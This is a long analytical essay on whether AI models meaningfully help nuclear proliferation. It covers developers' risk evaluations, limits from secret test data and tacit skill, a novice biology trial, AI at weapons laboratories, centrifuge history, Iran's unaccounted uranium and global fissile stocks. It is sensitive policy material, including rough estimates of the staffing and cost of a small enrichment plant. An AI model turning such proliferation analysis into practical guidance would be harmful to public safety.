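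The risk headings in Anthropic's system cards became narrower during 2026. In February, the card for Claude Opus 4.6 had a heading for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, from 28 May, describes the company's safety-policy tests as covering chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and serious misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions). The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, from 30 June, groups the risks in much the same way, and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from 24 July, has a part headed "CB evaluations".

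Anthropic's two chemical and biological (CB) thresholds, CB-1 and the more demanding CB-2, do not measure nuclear ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from 9 June, reports that the company considered CB-1 reached but not CB-2. Its later card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 kept the same two thresholds, again under chemical and biological risks. So the fact that a Claude model has not crossed CB-2 does not show whether it could design a nuclear weapon. The narrower heading does not necessarily mean that Anthropic stopped any nuclear testing. The tests under the wider heading had been mostly biological the year before, and the NNSA's work went on separately.

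OpenAI's ratings of Astra leave a similar gap, because they do not cover nuclear weapons. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, High for biological and chemical threats, and below High for AI self-improvement. The missing nuclear rating does not imply a Low one. OpenAI last gave a Low nuclear rating to o1, nearly two years and several generations of models before Astra.

A developer might publish no nuclear result because it ran no test, because the government ran one and classified the outcome, or because the developer tested the model itself and thought the result too uninteresting or too sensitive to publish. A classified or unpublished result might well be reassuring, but outsiders could not be sure.

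OpenAI's reasoning suggests a simpler explanation for the shortage of alarming results, which is that developers put their effort elsewhere. In the o1 system card, OpenAI said it concentrated on chemical and biological threats because they have the lowest barriers to entry of the catastrophic risks. This is a sensible way to ration testing, and the difficulty of getting fissile material is a large part of why the barriers to nuclear weapons are higher. But the argument can become circular. Developers test nuclear design less because they believe fissile material is the main barrier, and people may then take the shortage of alarming results as evidence that models can't design a usable weapon.

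The latest of these nuclear results with any detail are the GPT-4.5 scores of 27 February 2025, which were more than 19 months old by early October 2026. The specialists' ratings of o1 were 22 months old. On the evidence from OpenAI and Anthropic, the public knows something about the nuclear abilities of models from 2024 and early 2025, but almost nothing about those of the much more capable models that followed. Google and xAI also publish reports on their models, and a newer result from either would shorten this gap.

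OpenAI's biological ratings suggest how quickly an assessment can go out of date. In February 2025 OpenAI rated deep research Medium for chemical and biological threats, and thought its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In September 2026 it was treating Astra as High, the level it reserves for that kind of help, partly as a precaution. Nuclear ability may have grown more slowly, because so much of the engineering is secret. But OpenAI's nuclear assessment of deep research comes from the same February 2025 system card, and nobody has publicly repeated those nuclear tests on Astra to see whether it still holds.

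## Why a plausible design may not be a usable one

Without recent test results to cite, people who believe that current models cannot design a usable weapon usually point to information missing from the models' training data, the difficulty of checking whether a design works, and practical skill that can't be learned from text.

A few years ago, another reason to doubt that AI models could design a usable nuclear weapon was that they were bad at difficult science. That reason is much weaker now. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored more than twice the human experts' average on virology questions. This doesn't show that Astra could design a bomb, because virology is not weapons physics and answering questions is easier than designing a machine. But the argument that it couldn't now has to be based on obstacles that even a more capable model would face.

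### Information the models never saw

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large AI companies, has a background in nuclear safety. She argues that a large language model is only as good as the text it was trained on. According to a short summary from the institute, she says that if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, it cannot reveal any, and Anthropic's nuclear classifier is irrelevant.

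Her argument is strongest for facts that people can learn only through measurement. The nuclear powers spent decades studying how materials behave in a nuclear explosion, and they kept most of the results secret. A model can estimate what an instrument recorded in a secret test, but it can't confirm the estimate by reasoning alone. Much of the engineering detail needed to turn a physics design into workshop drawings is also secret.

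The argument is weaker for anything a capable person could work out. Dobson and Selden had no access to nuclear secrets either, and an experienced weapon designer thought their bomb would have worked. So the lack of secrets in a model's training data doesn't by itself show that the model would fail. Khlaaf also needs to show that the model is worse than two able physicists at filling the gaps by calculation. That depends on the model's ability, which could improve even if the training data stayed the same.

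In *AI “Born Secret”?*, Kylie Zhang and Peter Henderson of Princeton University give reasons to worry about public information. They revisit the government's argument against *The Progressive* that Morland's article was dangerous because it contained ideas "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another", even though the underlying information was public. Language models are well suited to combining scattered statements. Zhang and Henderson want the government to examine AI systems that can do scientific research on their own, because such a system might use other software tools to reconstruct nuclear secrets.

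They also suggest that the danger grows as models approach the ability of an undergraduate physicist like John Aristotle Phillips. But Dobson and Selden are a more relevant standard, because Phillips left only a rough sketch, and a model that matched him would fall short of a usable design.

The public record may also contain real secrets. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie recounts in *Knowing Machines* that, around the time of the *Progressive* case, a student working for the American Civil Liberties Union looked through the public shelves of the Los Alamos library and found a weapons report that officials had declassified by mistake. A developer that trains a model on a large part of the internet can't be certain that the training data contains no such material.

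However, public writing about nuclear weapons also contains guesses and mistakes, which can go uncorrected for decades because of official secrecy. A model trained on this material learns the errors along with the facts, and neither the model nor its user can reliably tell them apart. Collecting more public sources doesn't solve the problem if they copied one another.

Anthropic justifies its nuclear safeguards mainly by saying that, as models become more capable, it needs to watch whether they can give users dangerous technical knowledge. Khlaaf could be right that the Claude of 2025 had no nuclear secrets to reveal, and Anthropic could still be right to prepare for a later model that can deduce some. Neither has published a test that would settle the matter. Anthropic may have learned more from the NNSA than it is free to publish, but an AI company also benefits when people think its products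 are powerful.

Newer models have probably narrowed this gap for information that is public or can be calculated from public sources, but they have not narrowed it for secret measurements, which somebody would have to leak. AI could create a new way for those measurements to leak. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, considers modeling how warheads age one of the less risky uses of AI, since the work stays largely inside the Department of Energy. But it warns that an insufficiently secure model could leak technical data about the weapons. A spy who copied such a model might get information that no public chatbot was trained on.

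### Finding out whether a design works

Weapon designers rely on large computer programs, called codes, to calculate what happens when a nuclear weapon explodes. A code can solve its equations correctly and still predict the wrong result. The equations may leave out something important, or a programmer may have entered the wrong data on how a material behaves at very high temperatures and pressures. Designers find these errors by comparing the code's predictions with experimental results, a process called validation.

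In July 1944, the scientists at Los Alamos abandoned their first design for a plutonium bomb because of a property they had not measured when they planned it. They had based the design on tiny samples made in laboratory machines, and in the first half of that year they found that plutonium from reactors differed from these samples in a crucial respect. According to MacKenzie, colleagues had to persuade the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, not to resign. Some of the best physicists in the world had done the planning, but rechecking their calculations would not have revealed the problem, because the missing fact was not in anything they could read.

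American designers later used nuclear explosions to check their codes. Between 10% and 30% of US nuclear tests were for this purpose rather than for testing a particular weapon, according to research that Michael Aaron Dennis cites in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. The United States conducted more than a thousand tests, so even 10% is at least a hundred. Dennis writes that designers were often happy if the result came within 25% of their prediction.

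MacKenzie and his colleague Graham Spinardi interviewed designers at Los Alamos and Livermore as nuclear testing was coming to an end. In a 1995 newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they describe codes of up to a million lines that ran on the most powerful supercomputers of the day. The designers insisted that these codes did not remove the need for human judgement. Many also dreaded certifying weapons without tests, because a test could show them and everybody else whether their judgement was good.

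A group outside the laboratories could ask a 2026 model to write a simulation program and could rent computers to run it, but the group would have no nuclear test results to check the predictions against. A second model might catch an arithmetic error. But if both models had learned the same mistaken assumption from the same public literature, their agreement would only make the group more confident in a wrong answer. AI helps by making calculation easier, but calculation was not the main thing outsiders lacked, since Dobson and Selden managed with the computers of the 1960s.

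How much this matters depends on the device. The United States used the Hiroshima bomb without first testing one of that type, and it worked. Dennis attributes the lack of a test to a shortage of uranium, so it's not clear how confident the designers were. A terrorist group willing to accept an unpredictable explosion, or none at all, would need much less validation than a government that needs a dependable missile warhead. For the warhead, the lack of test data is a serious obstacle that a better language model does little to remove.

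### AI inside the weapon laboratories

The US weapon laboratories do have test data, and they have begun to use commercial AI models. The NNSA (2025) announced on 28 August 2025 that Los Alamos was running OpenAI's o-series reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer. Los Alamos had moved Venado to a classified network earlier that year and shares it with researchers at Livermore and Sandia, the other two NNSA laboratories.

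The NNSA said that Venado would help scientists study how plutonium ages and guard against biological threats, among other work. The agency's acting head, Teresa Robbins, also mentioned analysing diagnostic data, designing better experiments and running facilities more efficiently. None of these tasks amounts to designing a new weapon. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, said on a visit to Los Alamos that work which had taken years could happen in months. He was speaking about his own company's product, and the announcement includes no weapons result to check his claim against.

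Los Alamos has published more about Prospero, a language model for research on inertial confinement fusion. In this kind of fusion, scientists compress a tiny quantity of fuel until atomic nuclei join and release energy. Physicist Radha Bahukutumbi chose the subject because it is difficult, has experimental data, and produces results relevant to the laboratory's national security mission. *When AI meets fusion* (Gibson, 2026) describes how her team developed the model with the chip company NVIDIA.

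The team gave Prospero 1.3 million documents of fusion research and tested it on questions from the laboratory's own experts. NVIDIA used another language model to write 33,000 more questions and picked 600 at random, which the experts cut to 450. After analysing Prospero's answers, the scientists concluded that it had learned about fusion without getting worse at basic science. Gibson's article doesn't give the scores.

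As of April 2026, the team had not yet worked out how to feed Prospero data from real experiments. Bahukutumbi said the ultimate test would be to ask it to design a new experiment, have scientists carry it out, and then ask Prospero to improve on the result. She described Prospero as an assistant and said fusion research would still rely on human expertise. So even with more than a million specialist documents and staff at a weapons laboratory to correct it, the model had not yet shown that it could design something new that worked.

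President Trump's Genesis Mission is more ambitious. In November 2025 he ordered the Department of Energy to lead a national effort to speed up research with AI. The department then published 26 challenges for the programme, seven of them on nuclear weapons and national security, according to Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*. One plan is to have AI search the department's archive of classified experiments and weapons tests, along with unclassified nuclear research, some of it on paper or photographic film. Another is an automated system to schedule non-nuclear experiments, adjust them while they run and analyse the results. A third would help designers pass their work to the people who produce the weapons.

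These are plans, and the Department of Energy may find that some of them don't work. Herbert Lin of Stanford University expects the old records to contain interesting things nobody has noticed. But when discussing the use of AI to assess nuclear attacks, he also warned that many people wrongly treat AI as an oracle that can tell them the truth.

All of these projects depend on things an outside group lacks. Laboratory staff can give a model secret records, compare its output with validated codes and real experiments, and ask a colleague with decades of experience whether an answer makes sense. They are also mostly maintaining weapons that already work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a February 2026 meeting of more than 60 specialists, who thought AI might automate parts of weapons research, particularly where a lot of data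 has accumulated. These parts include simulating explosions and studying how weapons age, areas where an outsider has the least data.

The laboratories' use of AI suggests that commercial reasoning models are useful in such work when experts supply what the models lack. This matters more for governments than for terrorists. A state with its own experimental records and trained scientists could set up a similar arrangement, perhaps with a freely downloadable model on its own computers. A terrorist group could rent a comparable model, but it would not have the experimental records.

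### Skill that nobody wrote down

People still have to turn a correct design into a working weapon. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that tacit knowledge is crucial to developing these weapons. Their everyday example is riding a bicycle, which most people can do but nobody learns from a list of instructions.

MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded from this that if every country stopped designing nuclear weapons and the last designers died without training successors, the weapons would in an important sense have been uninvented. Textbooks would survive, but a later generation would have to reinvent much of the craft. MacKenzie and Spinardi based their argument on interviews with nearly fifty current and retired members of the laboratories, on the Manhattan Project, and on how the bomb spread to other countries.

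The planners of the Manhattan Project badly underestimated the practical work. In May 1942 Oppenheimer wrote that about three experienced physicists, with perhaps three younger ones, could probably solve the theoretical problems of the bomb. That autumn, the first plan for the laboratory included space for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join because he thought putting a bomb together would be easy once the plutonium was available. By 1945 Los Alamos had a technical staff of around 3,000. Some of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium there, but many of the staff worked on engineering tasks that the physicists had thought simple.

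Other countries struggled even when they had an American design to copy. In June 1945, the physicist and Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists still took four years to explode a copy, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build and explode the original. MacKenzie and Spinardi take this as evidence of missing skills. But the Soviet Union also had to build a plutonium industry in a country devastated by war, so the four years don't show how much of the delay came from difficulties with the design.

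When the Livermore laboratory opened in 1952, its designers had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, and they didn't have to build an industry to get material. Their first two tests still failed, and one explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing. Dennis attributes the failures partly to a lack of experience. He also notes that Livermore was trying new materials and techniques, and a team copying an old design might have done better.

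Pakistan's engineers may have been such a team. According to news reports that Dennis cites, China gave Pakistan a bomb blueprint and enough highly enriched uranium for two weapons in 1982. He thinks the gift did little to speed up the programme, because the engineers still had to learn how to build the device. If the reports are right, this is important evidence that material and a good design are not always enough. But Dennis had no access to classified information, and Pakistan's government may have had other reasons to move slowly.

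Dennis expects a programme without tacit knowledge to fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but he doesn't think this would stop a determined country. He calls the lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" and says the delay gives other governments time to respond. Manufacturers can also build skill into equipment. Early users of PCR, a method for copying DNA, depended on a technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory, but a laboratory can now buy a machine and train somebody to use it.

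MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged limits to their argument. A new programme can learn from earlier ones how hard the task is, and it can recruit people with skills from nuclear power or conventional weapons. They also could not rule out that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly. Their argument therefore applies most strongly to the reliable weapons that states build, and is much less reassuring about crude devices.

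AI can help with some tacit knowledge but not all of it. Some was never written down only because nobody took the trouble, and a model that answers questions or examines a photograph of a failed attempt might supply a reasonable substitute. Other skills come only from repeated practice. The most valuable skill in a weapon laboratory may be judging what a seemingly small change will do. Dennis reports that the laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapon designer, and that the United States had only about 50 people at that level at the height of the Cold War. They had learned by making predictions and checking them against tests, which a model trained on public text has not done.

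### What happened when novices used AI in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models help beginners with practical biology work. They ran a randomised trial in a Massachusetts laboratory from June to August 2025 with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Of these, 77 could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. The models' safety classifiers were switched off, so there were fewer safeguards to limit their help.

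The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together represented the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave them objectives but no instructions, and chose completion of the three central tasks in advance as the main measure of success. Four participants with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

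So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues estimated afterwards that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. The AI group also got further through the work, with higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. The evidence suggests that AI helped modestly and that a very large benefit for those users and models is unlikely.

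How participants used the models is at least as relevant to weapon design as the final scores. On a task that involved analysing genetic sequences, the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI first requested materials sooner than those without it, but their requests were correct about as often. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise a bad answer or ask the right follow-up question. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone do delicate work teaches more than reading about it.

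The trial is only an analogy for building a nuclear device, and its results may not carry over to a weapon project. Its participants were beginners working alone, whereas a serious weapon project would look for people with relevant training, who are better able to spot a model's mistakes and may get more out of it. The participants also had a fully equipped laboratory, and the trial left out the problem of acquiring materials.

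The models in the trial are also out of date. The newest, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, arrived during its last weeks, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst the most advanced AI could do. Later models may make fewer mistakes, and people are getting more practice using them. The trial therefore can't establish that the models of late 2026 would give a novice only modest help.

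Unlike weapon builders, the participants could try each task as often as they liked, and they got results within 24 hours when they submitted DNA for analysis. A group with enough fissile material for one device could practise some of the work with other materials, but it would have only one chance to test the whole design.

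## Making weapon-usable material: cost, scale and time

Terrorists would have to steal or buy fissile material, but a state can try to make its own. Fissile material remains the main barrier for such a state only if producing it is harder than designing and building the weapon.

### Where the Manhattan Project's money went

The cost of the first bombs is the best-known evidence that producing the material is the hard part. *Atomic Audit* (1998), edited by Stephen Schwartz, is a history of US spending on nuclear weapons, and Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives the figures. The project cost $1.89 billion from 1942 to the end of 1945, or about $21.6 billion in 1996 dollars. Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which enriched uranium, took $1,188 million, or 63%. Hanford in Washington State, which made plutonium, took $390 million, or 21%. Los Alamos, which designed the bombs, took $74 million,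 or just under 4%.

The two production sites therefore cost about 21 times as much as Los Alamos. Together they account for 84% of the total, a little less than the "more than 90%" that Matthew Bunn gave the Canadian parliamentary committee. But the table lists heavy-water plants and "special operating materials" separately, and including them brings production's share to just over 90%. Even a free and flawless bomb design in 1942 would have saved the US government less than 4% of the total cost.

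The ratio exaggerates what a later country would have to pay for material. The Americans didn't know which method would work, so they paid for several at once. Oak Ridge had three enrichment plants, each using a different process, and the two largest took more than half the project's budget. They also built Hanford to make plutonium. A country that starts today knows which methods work and can choose one. Some of the wartime plants also kept supplying the American arsenal for many years. Brookings divides the cost by the four devices finished by August 1945 and gets $5 billion each in 1996 dollars, but a fifth bomb would have cost far less.

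The ratio of costs also doesn't measure difficulty. Physicists cost less than factories, but few countries in 1943 could have assembled the staff of Los Alamos, however much they spent. The table also leaves out some of the work of turning a device into a weapon, such as modifying 46 bombers and training their crews. Los Alamos was inexpensive only by comparison, since its $74 million equals about $845 million in 1996 dollars.

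According to the figures, making the material dominated the cost of the first bombs, but it would not necessarily dominate the cost of a new programme, because the machines used to make it have changed.

### How long other countries needed

The gas centrifuge, which most enrichment plants now use, changed the costs of enrichment. American officials saw early on that it might help other countries get the bomb. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) includes a secret February 1960 study by Union Carbide, a contractor to the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran American nuclear weapons production. The company estimated that a highly industrial country such as Germany or Sweden would need about five years to produce HEU with centrifuges, and an intermediate one such as Israel or Brazil about six and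 a half. A country with little industry, such as Cuba or Egypt, would need about eight years and help from an industrial country.

Union Carbide revised these estimates in 1964, after trying the technology itself. It now thought an industrial country would need eight years, or five if it had some technical knowledge of American work. An intermediate country would need nine years, or seven with that knowledge. A country without industry could not do it alone, but might manage in about nine years with foreign advisers, imported equipment and knowledge of the American programme. The estimates are rough, since the company knew its own experience much better than anybody else's, but by its figures information would save two or three years out of eight or nine.

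Pakistan got such information through A. Q. Khan, a technologist who stole centrifuge blueprints in the mid-1970s from a Dutch plant belonging to URENCO, a British, Dutch and West German enrichment company. Within a few years Pakistan had bought equipment from several suppliers and set up a secret plant at Kahuta. It tested nuclear weapons in 1998. The United States and its allies had tried to stop or slow the programme, but the National Security Archive calls their effort half-hearted, because Cold War priorities interfered. Pakistan's success is therefore poor evidence of what export controls could have achieved with a more determined effort.

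South Africa developed its own enrichment process and had six finished bombs by the end of the 1980s. It never conducted a confirmed nuclear test, and it gave up the weapons for political reasons. Once it had the uranium, neither weapon design nor the lack of a test prevented it from building a small arsenal.

After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq put much of its effort into secret enrichment. When the Gulf War interrupted the work in 1991, Iraq still had not produced enough HEU for a bomb. The non-nuclear parts were also unfinished, according to the Carnegie handbook, so Iraq's case doesn't show whether material or engineering would have delayed it longer.

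Spending is harder to compare than time because governments hide the cost of secret programmes in other budgets. But wealth doesn't seem to have determined which countries succeeded. Iraq and Libya never produced enough material for one weapon despite their oil revenue, while Pakistan succeeded as a poor country.

### Libya had the documents

Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya had wanted nuclear weapons for decades when it turned in the late 1990s to Khan, who was by then selling abroad the centrifuge technology he had helped develop in Pakistan. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) traces the spread of the centrifuge from the Netherlands to Pakistan and from there to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Buying the technology was meant to spare Libya the years of development that Union Carbide had described. Around 2001 or 2002, Libya's suppliers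 also gave it documents on designing and making a nuclear weapon.

The documents brought Libya no closer to a bomb. Libyan officials later told international inspectors that nobody in the country had been competent to evaluate them. Libya also had no HEU and never got an enrichment plant working. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. That December, after secret talks with Britain and the United States, Gaddafi's government announced that it was giving up the programme. According to Wood and colleagues, most of the equipment then went to the United States.

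Libya had money, a willing supplier and someone else's design, but it lacked an organisation that could use them. Kemp, one of the three scholars who traced the centrifuge's spread, told MIT News' *3 Questions* that domestic political, bureaucratic and cultural institutions seem to have limited Libya, and possibly Iraq. He thinks a state that buys the components must still know how to run a research and development programme.

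Libya is the clearest historical example of a design arriving before the material. The lack of material was enough to keep Libya from having a bomb in 2003, which supports the view that fissile material is the main barrier, with two qualifications. Gaddafi stopped for political reasons, so nobody knows whether his engineers would eventually have produced highly enriched uranium. Libya also lacked the expertise to judge a weapon design, so it would probably have struggled to build the weapon even with the uranium.

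### Kemp's objection

The most serious challenge to the idea that production remains out of reach also comes from Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who had advised the US State Department on nonproliferation, the effort to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) argues that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help and without materials that export controls could block. Nuclear technology has not advanced while ordinary manufacturing has improved, so a machine that once needed the best workshops no longer does. Kemp told MIT News that the technical barrier slowly disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s.

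His evidence is mostly historical. He studied about twenty centrifuge programmes, interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, and drew on studies that the American and British governments had kept secret. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear material, summarises the result in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*: 13 of the 20 states that built enrichment facilities did so without outside help. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) gives 14 countries out of 21 programmes, which is also about two-thirds.

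In one American case, the Commission paid Union Carbide to see what a small centrifuge programme could do, after learning about a simple Soviet design from an Austrian scientist who had worked on it. By Kemp's account, which the National Security Archive repeats, a team of no more than 15 people mastered the main difficulties within 15 months. Even before that, an official at the Commission had written that 20 to 30 countries besides West Germany and the United States had the skills to develop the technology, a worry that Washington held in private half a century before Kemp revived it.

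In an article that Milan (2025) quotes in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, Kemp writes that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant able to enrich uranium for one bomb a year, perhaps for as little as $20 million in 2014. Oak Ridge, a far larger operation from the 1940s, cost $13.6 billion in 1996 dollars, several hundred times as much.

At that price, the 21-to-1 ratio might disappear. In 1977 the Office of Technology Assessment estimated that the rest of the work would cost a few tens of millions of dollars, which is several times more in today's dollars. If Kemp is right, a state could now spend more on the weapon than on the enrichment plant. But $20 million is the low end of his estimate and covers only the plant. It presumably leaves out the cost of failed attempts, secrecy, and any sanctions that might follow discovery.

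Kemp's history shows that many of the states that tried to build centrifuges succeeded, which is a narrower claim than the one in his abstract about "nearly all states". These states include Italy and Sweden, which were hardly typical, and governments that doubted their own ability may never have tried. Former technical directors may also remember their work as more independent than it was. These are reasons to doubt the word "nearly", but a middle-income country with competent engineers and a patient government could probably still build centrifuges.

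The materials premise can still hold if we accept that much, because a step can become much easier and still be the hardest one. Six years before his article, Kemp himself, with Wood and Glaser, had called fissile material production "the most difficult step in building a nuclear weapon." But people who repeat the materials premise often mean something stronger, that the difficulty of production will stop a determined state, and Kemp's argument undermines that belief.

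### What still slows a state down

Export controls can delay a nuclear programme even where they can't prevent it. Jenkins, who largely agrees with Kemp, notes that controls force a state to develop centrifuges itself and spend time fixing the resulting problems. Kemp accepts this and does not want to abolish the controls. Nextgov reports that he considers them useful against more advanced centrifuges and other routes to the bomb, and that they can add to the internal weaknesses of states like Libya and Iraq. A delay of several years is useful if other governments use it to negotiate, or if the leader who wanted the bomb loses power.

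The delay is less useful if nobody knows the programme exists. Allison and Herzog treat enrichment as hard to hide, but Kemp thinks a secret centrifuge plant is enormously difficult to detect. Known cases support both views to some extent. Iran's centrifuge work stayed largely secret until 2002, and before the 1991 war inspectors had no idea how large Iraq's programme was. Yet outsiders learned of Iran's plants long before it could have built a bomb, and Western intelligence agencies were watching Libya's suppliers before the ship sailed. Detection through purchases, informers and intercepted messages doesn't depend on the size of the building. However, the known cases exclude any programme that stayed hidden.

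Political choice may have prevented more bombs than controls or detection. Kemp told MIT News that most countries that developed centrifuges stopped short of building weapons and seemed content to have the capability in case they needed it later. Jenkins counts nine states known or suspected of secret nuclear activities after joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. All but two, Iraq and Syria, chose or agreed to stop well before they had a weapon. His 2014 count omits North Korea, which joined the treaty, withdrew and tested a bomb, so it makes the record look slightly better than it is. Kemp concludes that governments should pay more attention to why states want the bomb, including the threats they face and the status they hope to gain.

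Kemp's figures make production by a terrorist group look only slightly more feasible. A rich organisation could find $20 million, and a team of 15 is small enough to recruit. But the 15 people at Union Carbide worked for a company that ran enrichment plants for the government, started from a proven design and did not have to hide from the authorities. They were also testing what a small programme could do, and nobody asked them to produce material for a weapon. A terrorist group would have to obtain raw uranium and keep engineers and technicians together at one site for years without being raided. Bunn's judgement that production is beyond any plausible terrorist group still looks right, though now more because of the difficulty of organising the work and avoiding detection than because of money.

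AI might help with some of this work, particularly the troubleshooting a state has to do because of export controls. But an AI model could not have given Libya a functioning research organisation, and building the plant would still take people, equipment and a site.

### Iran's missing uranium

Iran has already overcome the difficulty of producing the material. It is the only NPT member without nuclear weapons to have enriched uranium to 60%. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90%, and the Associated Press describes the difference as a short technical step. Iran's government says its nuclear work has always been peaceful, while the IAEA and Western governments say it had an organised weapons programme until 2003.

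The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (4 June 2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% on 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing its nuclear sites. This is the last good figure for the stockpile. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it, and the agency estimated the rest from Iran's declarations and the past output of its plants. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, has said the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to build them. He added that this did not mean Iran had one, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*.

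The United States joined the attacks on 22 June 2025, and that month's strikes destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants that inspectors knew well. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. In a report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA still could not verify where the 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium was or what state it was in, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. It also did not know where another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium was. Infobae's *El régimen de Irán volvió a amenazar a Rafael Grossi* (2026) reports that Grossi told reporters a few days later that the agency could not say what had happened to the highly enriched stock.

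According to the IAEA's June report, inspectors also cannot verify whether Iran has stopped enriching uranium or separating plutonium. They cannot count its centrifuges because since February 2021 they have had no access to the workshops that make and assemble them. Iran has also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan that no inspector has visited. According to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*, the agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains any nuclear material. Its inspectors had planned to visit on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began.

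After more than a year without inspections, the IAEA says only that it cannot rule out diversion of Iran's uranium. The missing information is not evidence that Iran has moved the uranium or is building a bomb. Grossi said in June 2026 that the "widespread impression" was that the stockpile was still near Isfahan. In February the agency saw vehicles regularly coming and going at the entrance to tunnels there that had held some of the uranium, but it could not tell from satellite pictures what they carried.

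Iran and the agency blame each other. Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador in Vienna, told the agency's board that the attacks had caused the loss of knowledge (Mehr News, *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*). The attacks did start it, but Iran has since prolonged it by refusing to admit inspectors to the bombed sites. In September 2026 the board reported Iran to the UN Security Council, the first such step in 20 years. On 29 November, Iran's nuclear chief Mohammad Eslami repeated that inspectors could not demand access to those sites until the agency condemned the attacks (Savage Minds, *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*). Inspectors have been able to visit the Bushehr power plant, but they can learn nothing there about the missing HEU.

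Bombing an enrichment plant can stop a state from making more material, but material it has already made may survive. If the 440.9 kg is intact and Iran can reach it, Iran has largely completed the most expensive part of a weapons programme. Help with design, including from AI, would then matter more to Iran than it did to Libya, which had a design but no uranium.

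## Stealing or buying weapon-usable material

A terrorist group cannot make its own fissile material, but there is no shortage of it in the world. Whether access remains the main barrier for such a group therefore depends on how hard existing stocks are to reach.

### How much there is, and who holds it

The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts, publishes the most widely used estimates. IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) puts the world total at the beginning of 2025 at about 1,240 tonnes of HEU, excluding fuel that has already been in a reactor, and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium. The figures for American and British weapon material are official, but many of the others are outside estimates "often with large uncertainties", according to IPFM's *Fissile material stocks*.

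About 1,100 tonnes of the HEU, or 89%, is in weapons or available for them. The rest includes fuel for ships and research reactors and material waiting to be diluted. By contrast, about 430 tonnes of the plutonium, or 75%, is not available for weapons, either because it came from civilian programmes or because its owners have promised not to use it in weapons. Britain has declared 116.8 tonnes of civilian plutonium and France 99.5 tonnes. Japan owns 44.4 tonnes, nearly all of the plutonium belonging to states without nuclear weapons, but IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026) reports that only 8.6 tonnes of it is in Japan.

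The civilian plutonium stock matters more for terrorism than the word "civilian" suggests, because a government's promise not to use it in weapons does not bind a thief.

International inspectors monitor only about 165 of those 430 tonnes and almost none of the HEU. They check whether a government has diverted its own material, while the government is responsible for protecting it from thieves. Material that inspectors don't monitor may therefore still be well protected, as in a warhead store guarded by many soldiers.

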